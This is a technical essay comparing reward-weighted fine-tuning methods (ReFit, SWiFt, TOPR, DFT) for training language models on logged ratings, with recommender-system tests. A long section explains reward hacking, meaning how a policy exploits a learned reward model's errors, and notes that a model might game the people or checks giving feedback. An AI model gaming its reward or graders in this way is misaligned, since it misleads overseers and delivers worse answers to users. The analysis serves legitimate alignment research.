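Linear weighting has little effect on the four responses. A has the lowest rating but remains the most likely response, at 36%. D's rating is 2.5 times A's, but the log has ten times as many records of A, so A still gets four times as much total weight as D.

The result also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. If the company added 10 to every rating, the weights would run from 12 to 15 and the model would give A 47% of the time, almost as often as the old system did. Subtracting 2 from every rating instead gives A zero weight, which removes it and raises the mean reward to 3.80. Both the mean reward and n_eff are then slightly higher than with exponential weighting at λ = 1. Linear weights have no temperature, but the choice of zero point controls how strongly they favour high rewards in much the same way.

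The lower-bound argument for linear weights holds for any zero point that leaves no reward negative, and the gap between the bound and the true expected reward shrinks as the zero point rises. This is a reason to subtract the lowest reward on the scale, which gives the worst-rated records zero weight.

### Exponential weights

With w = exp(r/λ), adding a constant to every rating doesn't affect the target policy, but stretching the scale does. If the company switches from five stars to ten and doubles its old ratings to match, the effect is the same as halving λ. With linear weights, adding a constant changes the target policy and stretching the scale doesn't.

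Exponential weights can overcome popularity, but they rely on few records to do it. At λ = 1, one record of D counts as much as 20 records of A. At λ = 0.5, it counts as much as 403, and the 50 records of D supply 65% of the total weight. Training also becomes uneven. With batches of eight, about a third contain a record of D, and those batches produce far larger gradients than the others. Developers usually cap very large gradients, which keeps training stable but also weakens the effect of the weights they chose.

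The company can check for this before training, since n_eff depends only on the rewards and λ. If it wanted the 1,000 records to be worth at least 200 equally weighted ones, it would need to keep λ at about 0.7 or higher.

An exponential weight is positive however low the reward, so training on a response that every reader hated still pushes its probability up slightly. If that is the only response to its prompt in the log, the model learns to imitate it a little and gets no training signal to avoid it.

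### Standardised weights

Mukherjee and colleagues also propose SWiFt, which standardises logged rewards in the way that GRPO does:

r̃(x, y) = (r(x, y) − μ(x)) / σ(x)

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for one prompt. Standardising solves the problem of generous and stingy users from the previous section, because every prompt's weights now have a mean of zero and the same spread. It can also exaggerate small differences. Rewards of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 get weights of −1, 0 and +1, the same as rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, even if the smaller differences are only noise.

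With one response per prompt, the chat company would have to replace μ(x) with an average over similar prompts or a learned estimate. Either way, about half of the total weight would be negative.

GRPO, however, applies this formula to outputs that the model has just generated, so subtracting the mean doesn't change the expected update, because the gradient of log π averages to zero over a model's own outputs. Over logged outputs, that gradient averages to the ordinary SFT update, so subtracting μ from every weight subtracts μ times the SFT update. This pushes the model away from the logged outputs as a whole. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that this biases their gradient estimate. They can bound the error, but SWiFt's objective, unlike ReFit's, is no longer a lower bound on the expected reward.

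### What a negative weight does

In the example, standardising gives A, B, C and D weights of −0.85, 0.28, 1.41 and 2.54. Because A's weight is negative, each A record adds 0.85 × log π(A) to the loss. This term goes to minus infinity as π(A) goes to zero, so the loss has no minimum. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes more generally that driving the probability of a single negative example to zero can improve such an objective without limit.

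A negative weight pushes probability away from an output without specifying where it should go. This is harmless with four possible responses, because the positive weights on the other three would divide the probability between them 20/50/30. But a language model has far more possible outputs. If the log contains only one badly rated answer to a prompt, the loss falls by the same amount whether the model moves to a better answer or to gibberish.

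A language model gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that penalising one token lowers its score and raises the scores of the others in proportion to their existing probabilities. The model becomes more likely to produce its next-best guesses, which helps if those guesses are good.

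Their analysis covers training on the model's own fresh outputs, where the penalty fades as a mistake becomes rare. The downward push on a wrong token of probability π is proportional to π(1 − π), which falls from 0.25 at a probability of 50% to about 0.01 at 1%. Once the model stops making a mistake, it generates no more examples of it to penalise.

A fixed log does not limit the updates in this way. The wrong answer stays in the data however unlikely it becomes under the model, and the gradient on each token is proportional to 1 − π, which rises from 0.5 to 0.99 as π falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Training therefore keeps changing parameters that the model also uses for everything else, even when the wrong answer has almost no probability left to lose.

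In an experiment in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and was then trained on them with a weight of +1 for correct solutions and −1 for wrong ones. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's outputs didn't contain a readable final answer.

The paper's own method, TOPR, restores the brake. Correct solutions get the usual SFT update, while each wrong one has its negative weight multiplied by

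min(πθ(y|x)/πβ(y|x), 1)

As the model becomes less likely to produce a wrong solution, this ratio falls towards zero and the penalty on that solution fades. TOPR stayed stable with no KL penalty. However, the ratio again requires the propensity score πβ(y|x). This was available in these experiments because the logging policy was the model at the start of the round, but the chat company may be unable to recover its scores.

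### Whether negative examples are worth the trouble

There is good evidence that wrong solutions are useful training data for reasoning problems. When *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* removed them from its GSM8K data, training was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy than TOPR, which kept them. Most of TOPR's advantage came from problems that the model otherwise solved rarely or never. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, TOPR almost doubled the base model's accuracy.

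The same experiments varied the balance between correct and wrong solutions, either by choosing different data or by changing the weights. Accuracy peaked when correct solutions made up about 10–20% of the total absolute weight before the taper, whereas filtering gives them all of the weight. If half the solutions in a dataset are correct, reaching 10% means weighting correct solutions by 0.2 and wrong ones by −1.8.

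Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight fresh attempts at each. One version learned only from correct attempts, which resembles filtered SFT, and another learned only from wrong ones. They measured Pass@k, the share of test problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

| Training signal | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.2% | 96.9% |
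| Correct attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with correct attempts weighted by 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% |

A model that never received credit for a correct answer improved its first-attempt score by 12.5 points. Training only on correct attempts raised that score nearly as much, but it made the model repeat solutions it had already found. Given 256 attempts, the model then solved fewer problems than before training. This loss of variety might matter to a company that offers several alternative answers or recommendations.

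These results may not fully carry over to a log of user ratings. The Qwen models were already good at mathematics, so probability taken from wrong answers could move to good ones. A wrong answer in mathematics is also definitely wrong, while a one-star rating may reflect a user's bad day. Finally, the chat company can't choose its failures as *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) does. That paper trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning, and cites earlier findings that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

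With a fixed log and unknown propensities, it seems safer to keep the weights positive, or to use mild negative weights and stop early. Netflix's ranking model *GenRec* (2026) follows the cautious approach, combining the outputs of several reward models into one weight per example and giving low-value or undesirable behaviour less weight. Netflix found that reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO brought further gains, but chose reward weighting for now because it was simpler, cheaper and more stable.

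### ReFit, SWiFt and filtering compared

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both of their rules on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six datasets: four sets of exam-style questions (ARC, MMLU, OpenBookQA and SciQA), one of database queries (CoSQL) and one of maths tutoring (MathDial). They generated 500 tasks for each dataset. Each task is a three-step conversation where a scripted teacher asks the model to solve a problem, think harder and give a final answer. The model attempted every task three times, with a different amount of randomness each time. GPT-4o then graded each conversation, and the reward was its overall grade, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

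GPT-4o could have graded any conversation, logged or not, so these experiments compare weighting rules and don't test training on human feedback. All the methods learned from the same logged conversations. In the table, "filtering" is STaR-GATE, which fine-tunes on the highest-scoring conversations, and "distilled" is a variant that adds distillation. The figures are percentages of correct final answers. "With reasoning" means the model was prompted to reason in a marked section before replying.

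| Setting | SWiFt | ReFit | Filtering | Distilled | DPO | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With reasoning* | | | | | | |
| ARC | 79.9 | 78.9 | 69.9 | 75.8 | 64.7 | 37.7 |
| MMLU | 70.3 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 27.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 68.1 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 69.0 | 61.9 | 36.3 |
| SciQA | 92.5 | 91.6 | 81.9 | 90.3 | 79.2 | 49.6 |
| CoSQL | 65.0 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 49.2 | 51.7 | 20.0 |
| MathDial | 19.3 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
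| *Without reasoning* | | | | | | |
| ARC | 77.8 | 77.3 | 79.7 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 56.5 |
| MMLU | 72.2 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 30.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 76.6 | 75.6 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 50.2 | 43.3 |
| SciQA | 95.0 | 94.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.1 | 65.2 |
| CoSQL | 65.8 | 62.5 | 60.8 | 20.8 | 28.3 | 12.5 |
| MathDial | 9.7 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |

SWiFt had the highest accuracy in seven of the 12 settings and tied with ReFit for the highest in an eighth. It beat plain filtering in ten. A step-by-step version of DPO, not shown in the table, did about as well as DPO.

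Many of the gaps are small, though. The standard errors for the trained models run from about 1 to 4 points, which is consistent with test sets of roughly 120 to 300 questions. SWiFt's lead over ReFit is within that noise everywhere except on MathDial with reasoning. Mukherjee and colleagues report that ReFit did significantly worse than SWiFt in three settings, but the gap in each is only about 3 points. They suggest that the optimiser, which adapts to the size of the gradient, hides part of the harm from poorly scaled rewards.

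The case for graded weights over filtering is stronger. With reasoning, SWiFt scored about 10 points higher than filtering on ARC, MMLU and SciQA. Without reasoning, its lead was at most 5 points, and filtering scored higher on ARC. DPO's scores with reasoning are hard to interpret because, on the four exam-style datasets, the DPO models produced the marked reasoning section in only 6–11% of conversations, compared with at least 96% for SWiFt and ReFit. On MathDial without reasoning, DPO got more than twice as many answers right as SWiFt.

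The grades from GPT-4o are more awkward, because training was supposed to raise them and in several tests they fell. On MMLU with reasoning, SWiFt and ReFit both averaged 5.59 overall, below the untrained model's 5.87. On CoSQL with reasoning, they scored 4.87 and 4.91, against 5.65 for the untrained model. Grades also fell in a smaller experiment where the model could ask the teacher clarifying questions. On SciQA questions, SWiFt raised accuracy from 6% to 26%, but the overall grade fell from 5.47 to 4.63.

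One of GPT-4o's separate grades was for choosing the correct answer. On MMLU with reasoning, the untrained model scored 6.57 on it, slightly above SWiFt's 6.42. This suggests that the untrained model often reached the right answer but didn't state it in a form that the accuracy test could match, which would explain how accuracy could more than double while the overall grade fell. If so, much of the accuracy gain over the untrained model came from learning how to present an answer. This would weaken the comparisons between trained models less.

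To check GPT-4o's grades, Mukherjee and colleagues had Claude 4 Opus regrade the ARC conversations with reasoning, and it also ranked ReFit and SWiFt highest. But several of its grades for filtering and for the untrained model are exactly 1.00 lower than GPT-4o's, with identical standard errors. This looks like a mistake in the table, so the second set of grades adds little evidence.

Doubling ReFit's training data to 2,000 conversations raised its accuracy on ARC from 73% to 75% with reasoning and from 67% to 76% without. In ten-step conversations, ReFit got 87% right and SWiFt 60%, but these figures come from only about 15 conversations.

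SWiFt used negative weights on logged data and did not collapse, but it made only one pass over a small dataset. The unprotected method in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* also did well early on, so SWiFt's results are weak evidence that its weights would be safe over a longer run.

### Weights that depend on the model

The rules so far fix each weight before training starts. Other methods compute weights from the model as it learns, usually on data already filtered to keep only examples with a reward of 1.

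Qin and Springenberg use importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) to tighten the bound for filtered SFT. Its weights have the form q(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), where π_ref produced the data and q is a distribution that can change with the model during training. An example gets more weight if it is more probable under q than under π_ref. When graded scores are available, they also suggest sampling examples in proportion to their scores, which amounts to linear weighting.

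iw-SFT reached 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and outperformed standard SFT on the same data. The AIME figure corresponds to 20 problems out of 30, so a single problem is worth more than 3 points.

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, weights every token by the probability that the model currently gives it:

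L(θ) = −E[Σₜ sg(πθ(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)) · log πθ(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

The symbol sg means that training treats the weight as a constant. The argument for this weight is that the SFT gradient looks like a reinforcement learning gradient with an extra factor of 1/π, which is very large for tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Multiplying by π cancels that factor, so training does less to make the model memorise unlikely details of its examples.

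Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% on five benchmarks before training. Training on 100,000 maths solutions raised its average to 18.0% with SFT and 31.6% with DFT. The 7B model rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with SFT and 37.2% with DFT. In a separate test with rewards, DFT beat DPO and RAFT and was competitive with PPO and GRPO.

DFT can also make a model worse. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama-2-7B was trained on 10,000 medical questions, SFT raised its average score on three medical tests from 31.4% to 33.4%, while DFT lowered it to 29.2%. The paper attributes the drop to a feedback loop in which DFT gives more weight to examples to which the model already assigns high probability, training raises that probability further, and the effective sample size shrinks. The model assigns low probability to the tokens of medical facts it hasn't learned,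 so DFT barely teaches them. With 100,000 questions, DFT scored 38.1% and SFT 35.7%.

Adding a small KL penalty for moving away from the base model raised the score on 10,000 questions to 42.0%. SFT with a KL penalty scored only 31.0%, so the penalty isn't enough by itself.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) weights in almost the opposite direction. The model attempts each problem twice to estimate its success rate p̂, and the method multiplies the SFT loss on an expert's solution by 1 − p̂. Problems that the model gets right both times drop out. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SFT lowered accuracy on a 500-problem MATH test from 56.4% to 52.2%, while the weighted version raised it to 57.4%. GRPO reached 59.4% with eight attempts per problem. GRPO's lead was much larger on the smallest model (36.2% against 24.2%), but it fell behind on some competition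 problems. The weighting method needs a checker, so it can't be used for ordinary chat.

These three weights measure how likely or difficult an example is for the model, so they can't replace feedback. For example, DFT could give a high weight to a popular bad answer left in the log. The weights are better suited to data already filtered by reward.

### Weights and long training

Positive weights can fail to separate good responses from bad ones when each prompt has only one response. In the four-response example, the responses share a prompt, so the model has to divide its probability between them. Almost every prompt in the chat company's log has just one response, and its loss is −w log π(y|x), which is smallest when π(y|x) = 1 for any positive w. A network large enough to memorise the log can therefore minimise the loss on all these responses at once, and it then reproduces the one-star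 answers as faithfully as the five-star ones.

The weights still affect the course of training, since the model learns heavily weighted records first. In *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) found that example weights influenced deep networks early in training, but that this effect diminished with further passes over the data. Some forms of regularisation restored part of the effect.

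Filtering avoids the problem, because a record with zero weight never enters the loss. For graded weights, the obvious precaution is to make few passes over the data, and ReFit and SWiFt each made one. The company could also hold out some prompts and check during training whether the model still gives well-rated responses a higher probability than badly rated ones.

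## How a learned reward model is exploited, and what changes without one

If the chat company chooses RLHF, its assistant can learn to score very well on the reward model while giving worse answers than it did before training. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. When the signal comes from a learned reward model, researchers also call it over-optimisation.

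It happens in steps:

1. The company fits the reward model to the logged responses. Its scores are fairly accurate for similar responses and are extrapolations for everything else.
2. During training, the assistant writes new responses, some of them unlike anything in the log.
3. The reward model overrates some of these, either by chance or because of a spurious feature, one that went along with good ratings in the log without causing them.
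4. The update makes the highest-scoring responses more likely, including the overrated ones.
5. The next batch contains more responses of this kind, and the cycle repeats. The average predicted score keeps rising, while true quality eventually falls.

Length is a common spurious feature. Suppose the longest logged answers have 400 words, and average ratings rise steadily with length, from 2 stars for the shortest answers to 4 for the longest. A reward model could learn to add one star for every 200 words. It would then predict 5 stars for 600 words and 6 for 800, although readers might find such answers tedious and rate them 3 and 2. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists other examples, such as confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that trigger high scores.

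### Why the top-scored response is usually overrated

A reward model that is right on average can still overestimate the response it scores highest. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 different responses to one prompt, and readers would give every one of them 3 stars. The reward model's errors are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of half a star. Its highest score will be about 4.6, because the response with the largest positive error gets the highest score. Choosing this response gains nothing, even though the reward model predicts a gain of 1.6 stars. The highest score would be about 3.8 with 10 responses and 4.9 with 10,000. With n responses, the overestimate grows roughly as √(2 log n) standard deviations.

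If the responses differ in quality, the search does some good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where the score is true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the fraction of the predicted gain that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When true quality and the reward model's error both have a standard deviation of half a star, half of the gain in score is a gain in true quality. Errors like these waste some of the optimization, but true quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

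True quality falls only if something else goes wrong, such as the reward model making much larger errors on unusual responses. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and think it causes most of the decline they observed. Suppose one in 1,000 of the assistant's responses is faulty. Readers would give it 1 star, but the reward model gives it 7 (its output can be any number, so it can exceed 5). The table shows the average result when the company uses best-of-n sampling, which means sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

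| Responses sampled | Top score, random errors only | True quality | Top score, with faulty responses | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 4.09 | 3.54 | 4.12 | 3.52 |
| 100 | 4.77 | 3.89 | 4.99 | 3.61 |
| 1,000 | 5.29 | 4.15 | 6.37 | 2.16 |
| 10,000 | 5.72 | 4.36 | 7.00 | 1.00 |

When best-of-n searches 100 responses, it finds a faulty one only 10% of the time and still helps. With 1,000 responses, it finds one 63% of the time, and the response it chooses is worse on average than one picked at random. If the company tested its reward model on 100 ordinary responses, it would probably miss the fault.

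### Measurements of over-optimisation

Measuring this with real people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

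The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, they found that two simple formulas fit the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the early gain and β measures how fast over-optimisation reduces it (this β is not the KL coefficient). With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

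Larger proxies were harder to exploit, as were proxies trained on more data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the policy five times larger hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. Adding a KL penalty had an effect like stopping training early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this last finding may depend on their training settings.

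They also estimate the gain from collecting new comparisons during training and using them to retrain the reward model. If the same total distance is split into k rounds, their formula predicts an extra βd·log k in gold score. The new labels correct errors in the regions the policy has moved into, but they don't remove the waste from ordinary random errors.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, their theory says that the achievable gain grows roughly as

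√min(log M, K)

Raising K above log M therefore brings no further benefit, and each extra unit of KL divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. The measured peaks fit √log M (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy) far better than M itself (0.571). A plain log M fits the smallest proxy almost equally well, so the evidence for the square root comes mainly from the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise flipped a third of the labels. More data delays over-optimisation, but each tenfold increase delays it by less than the one before.

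### Pessimistic reward models

Another approach is to make the reward model score responses conservatively when it has little data about them. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary reward model and search for its mistakes using best-of-64 sampling. They then train it to score the selected responses lower relative to responses from a reference policy, while still predicting the human preferences in its dataset. Repeating this lowers scores that the preference data don't support.

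They tested the method on summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. Another language model judged its pre-RLHF summaries better than human-written ones 25.6% of the time.

| Reward model | KL penalty in PPO | Win rate | Final KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

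Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model ruined the policy. Training against the pessimistic reward model did not, even though the policy moved a long way from its starting point. But the pessimistic method's best win rate was only 0.6 points above that of ordinary RLHF with the penalty, so on this task pessimism was mostly a substitute for the penalty. The gain was larger on a task of writing positive film reviews, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3% and ordinary RLHF scored 91.8%. The theoretical guarantee applies only to comparisons with policies that the preference data cover well.

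Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses were far from the SFT model's responses in the reward model's internal representation. Penalising that distance when training the policy is mathematically a form of pessimism, and it constrains the policy less than a KL penalty on every token.

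Caution in an offline stage of training may not carry over to a later stage with a reward model. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value holds the model closer to its reference. They then trained each version online against a group of learned reward models and measured true performance by accuracy on grade-school maths. Their measure of accumulated hacking rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

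This would matter to a company planning to follow cautious offline training with RLHF, but the evidence is weak. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The value of β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the online stage, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that cautious training makes a model's responses less varied, and the model therefore easier to push into reward hacking. But the three models had almost identical entropy, which measures this variety, before online training, and the derivation in the paper's appendix implies that entropy should rise with β.

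### DPO's implicit reward

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model and generates no new responses during training. They trained models of three sizes on summarisation with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with human-written ones. As the models moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell, much as in RLHF. When the KL constraint was loose, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not solve the problem, which fits the argument of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that fixing one bias redirects optimisation towards others.

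The cause is DPO's implicit reward, β log(πθ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, so both rewards can fall as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability must go to responses that nobody compared.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a reference model that gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a single comparison in which a person prefers B to A. Here are two policies that training might produce, with the implicit rewards at β = 1 in brackets.

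| Policy | A | B | C | Reward of B minus reward of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps C unchanged | 0.25 (−0.47) | 0.45 (0.41) | 0.30 (0) | 0.88 |
| Moves towards C | 0.10 (−1.39) | 0.20 (−0.41) | 0.70 (0.85) | 0.98 |

The policy that shifts probability towards C has the larger gap and therefore the lower DPO loss. It also gives C the highest implicit reward, although C never appeared in the data. In RLHF, the policy has to find the responses that the reward model overrates, but in DPO the reward and the policy are the same network, so overrating a response also makes it more likely.

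Contradictory preferences make this worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues show that if one person prefers response A to B and another prefers B to A, the loss is lowest whenever the two responses have equal implicit rewards. If the reference model assigns A and B equal probability, the policy could minimize the loss by giving each a probability of 50%, or by giving almost all the probability to a third response, C, and splitting the rest equally between A and B.

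Experiments confirm that probability shifts to responses outside the data. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the total probability of the preferred and rejected responses declined gradually during training. Im and colleagues add a penalty for changes in this total, which raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on a chat benchmark by more than 20% in relative terms. Implicit reward models seem to have more trouble with new responses than with new prompts. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) cites a proof that they can generalise well to unseen prompts when the possible responses stay the same.

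DPO can also go wrong on responses that are in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, construct a case with three possible responses, where the data cover the best one well and include a poor one only once. People's choices are partly random, so the poor response sometimes wins its only comparison. DPO then increasingly favours it, and the data contain no other comparison involving that response to correct the mistake. There is at least about a 10% chance that the trained policy falls more than 0.15 short of the best available policy, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. This can happen even when the policy stays close to its initial model.

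### What reward weighting changes

Each term of the reward-weighted loss pairs a logged response with the reward it received. A response outside the log has no term and no score, so it can't be overrated. If the model gives such a response more probability, it has less left for the logged responses to that prompt. This raises the reward-weighted loss as long as the weights are positive, but it doesn't necessarily raise DPO's loss.

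Suppose that in the four-response example, the reward model scores A, B, C and D perfectly, but the old system would also write a faulty fifth response once in 1,000 attempts. As before, readers would give the faulty response 1 star, but the reward model gives it 7. The log has only 100 records and doesn't contain this response. The table compares the ideal policy under RLHF, using the old system as its reference, with the ideal policy under exponential reward weighting.

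| β or λ | Faulty response under RLHF | Predicted reward under RLHF | True reward under RLHF | True reward under reward weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 3.90 | 3.65 | 3.76 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 5.56 | 3.07 | 4.55 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 6.96 | 1.07 | 4.94 |

The two methods share a formula, but RLHF applies it to every response the policy could write, so the faulty response gets most of the probability as the KL penalty weakens. Reward weighting applies the formula only to logged responses, which don't include the faulty one. If the log did include it, its 1-star rating would give it a very small weight. The last column makes reward weighting look better than it is, because its figures assume the ratings are accurate and, at λ = 0.25, depend almost entirely on five records.

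An undeserved high rating can still mislead the method, but only to a limited extent. If one bad response rated 5 stars is added to the larger log of 1,000 records, which contains 50 copies of D with 5 stars, the bad response's target probability is at most 1 in 51, or about 2%, at any temperature.

Exponential reward weighting rules out the kind of failure that Chidambaram and colleagues saw in their experiments, where PPO and DPO collapsed while optimising for a learned reward model's scores. Their description of the method as "immune to reward hacking" is too broad, because a policy can also learn to game the people or checks that give the feedback.

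The trained model can still write responses that aren't in the log, because it has to generalise to new prompts, and it will sometimes do so badly. If the best-rated answers in the log have about 400 words, the new model will tend to write answers of about that length, and some will run longer. But nothing in the loss pushes its answers towards 800 words. Training on the logged answers also teaches the model where to stop, whereas a reward model that adds a star for every 200 words keeps rewarding longer answers.

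Not scoring new responses also has a drawback. When a reward model correctly gives a bad new response a low score, RLHF trains the policy to avoid it. Reward-weighted SFT does not score the model's own responses, so if the model generalises in a way that produces bad ones, training does not correct them before users see them.

The company could also bring over-optimisation back by using a reward model after training. Using one to choose among ten saved versions of the assistant carries a small risk because the search is small. But if the deployed assistant writes 1,000 responses to every prompt and shows the one with the highest score, the faulty response is a problem again.

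### When a reward model scores only the logged responses

The intermediate option uses a reward model only to re-score the log, much as Netflix does in GenRec. The reward model's errors then distort the weights, but the policy can't search for new responses that exploit those errors.

Suppose the reward model gives response A 3 stars when its true reward is 2. At λ = 1, the target policy's average true reward drops from 3.76 to 3.41, still well above the logging policy's 2.75.

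There is also a general limit on the damage. Take a prompt with several logged responses, and let ε be the reward model's largest error on any of them. Exponential weights shift probability towards higher scores, so the target policy's average predicted reward is at least as high as the logging policy's. For either policy, the average predicted reward is within ε of the average true reward. It follows that

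true reward of the target policy ≥ true reward of the logging policy − 2ε

Chidambaram and colleagues prove a bound of this form for random noise in observed rewards. The same reasoning applies to RLHF, but there ε must cover every response the policy might generate. The faulty response alone makes ε equal to 6, which is too large for the bound to be useful on a five-star scale.

If rating errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s and unrelated to quality, then in a large log the responses are overrated by s²/λ on average after exponential weighting. When s is half a star, that is 0.25 stars at λ = 1 and 0.5 stars at λ = 0.5. By comparison, the highest-rated of 10,000 equally good responses would be overrated by about 1.9 stars. Longer training doesn't increase the weighted average error, because the weights are fixed.

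Spurious features are a more serious concern. When one user gives an undeserved 5 stars, other users' ratings of similar responses can partly offset it. But if a reward model gives long answers extra credit for their length, it overrates all the long answers in the log, and adding more records of the same kind doesn't cancel the error. The company therefore has to choose between noisy individual ratings and smoother scores with shared errors. If it uses the scores, it should score each response with a reward model that wasn't trained on that response's rating, because otherwise the model may repeat the memorised rating along with its noise.

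This option becomes less safe as the number of responses to choose from grows. Aouad and colleagues tested exponential weights on a fixed pool of 8,192 responses per prompt, scored by their proxy models, and the limit set by the amount of preference data was much the same as with best-of-n. A pool that large can contain badly overrated responses, because the largest of 8,192 random errors is typically about 3.8 standard deviations, compared with about 1 for a prompt with four logged responses. If the company adds newly generated responses to its log and scores those with the reward model too, as RAFT does, every addition widens the search, and with enough additions the company is again optimising against the reward model.

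## Tests in recommender systems

Recommender systems collect the data that reward-weighted SFT needs: a user's history, the item the user chose next, and often a rating. In the most direct test so far, Chidambaram and colleagues compared linear and exponential weighting with plain imitation and with two methods that optimise a learned reward model. Their results strongly favour weighting. Live tests at Netflix and at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, had more mixed results.

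### An offline comparison

The experiments used three public sets of ratings and a private one from Netflix.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions per user | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3,706 | 166 | 1,530 |
| MovieLens 20M | 138,493 | 26,744 | 144 | 40,667 |
| Amazon Books | 811,227 | 695,762 | 14 | 424,271 |
| Netflix | Millions | Thousands | Tens | Thousands |

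For each dataset, Chidambaram and colleagues first trained the behaviour cloning baseline, HSTU, a transformer-style network that predicts the next item from a user's history. They then trained a small reward model on top of the same network to predict the rating a user will give the item they have just chosen.

The experiments then tested whether four other methods could improve on the baseline: linear weighting, exponential weighting, PPO on the reward model's scores, and DPO. The datasets contain no preference pairs for DPO, so the policy generated two items at a time, and the item with the higher reward-model score was treated as the better one. Unlike standard DPO, this version uses a reward model to score items that the user never rated.

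In each test case, the model ranked the catalogue and was scored on where it placed one hidden item that the user later chose. The tests counted only hidden items that the user rated 4.5 or higher, because the aim was to find items people would love, not just choose. The main metric, NDCG@10, is 1/log₂(rank + 1) if the hidden item is in the top ten and zero otherwise. First place scores 1, second 0.63 and tenth 0.29.

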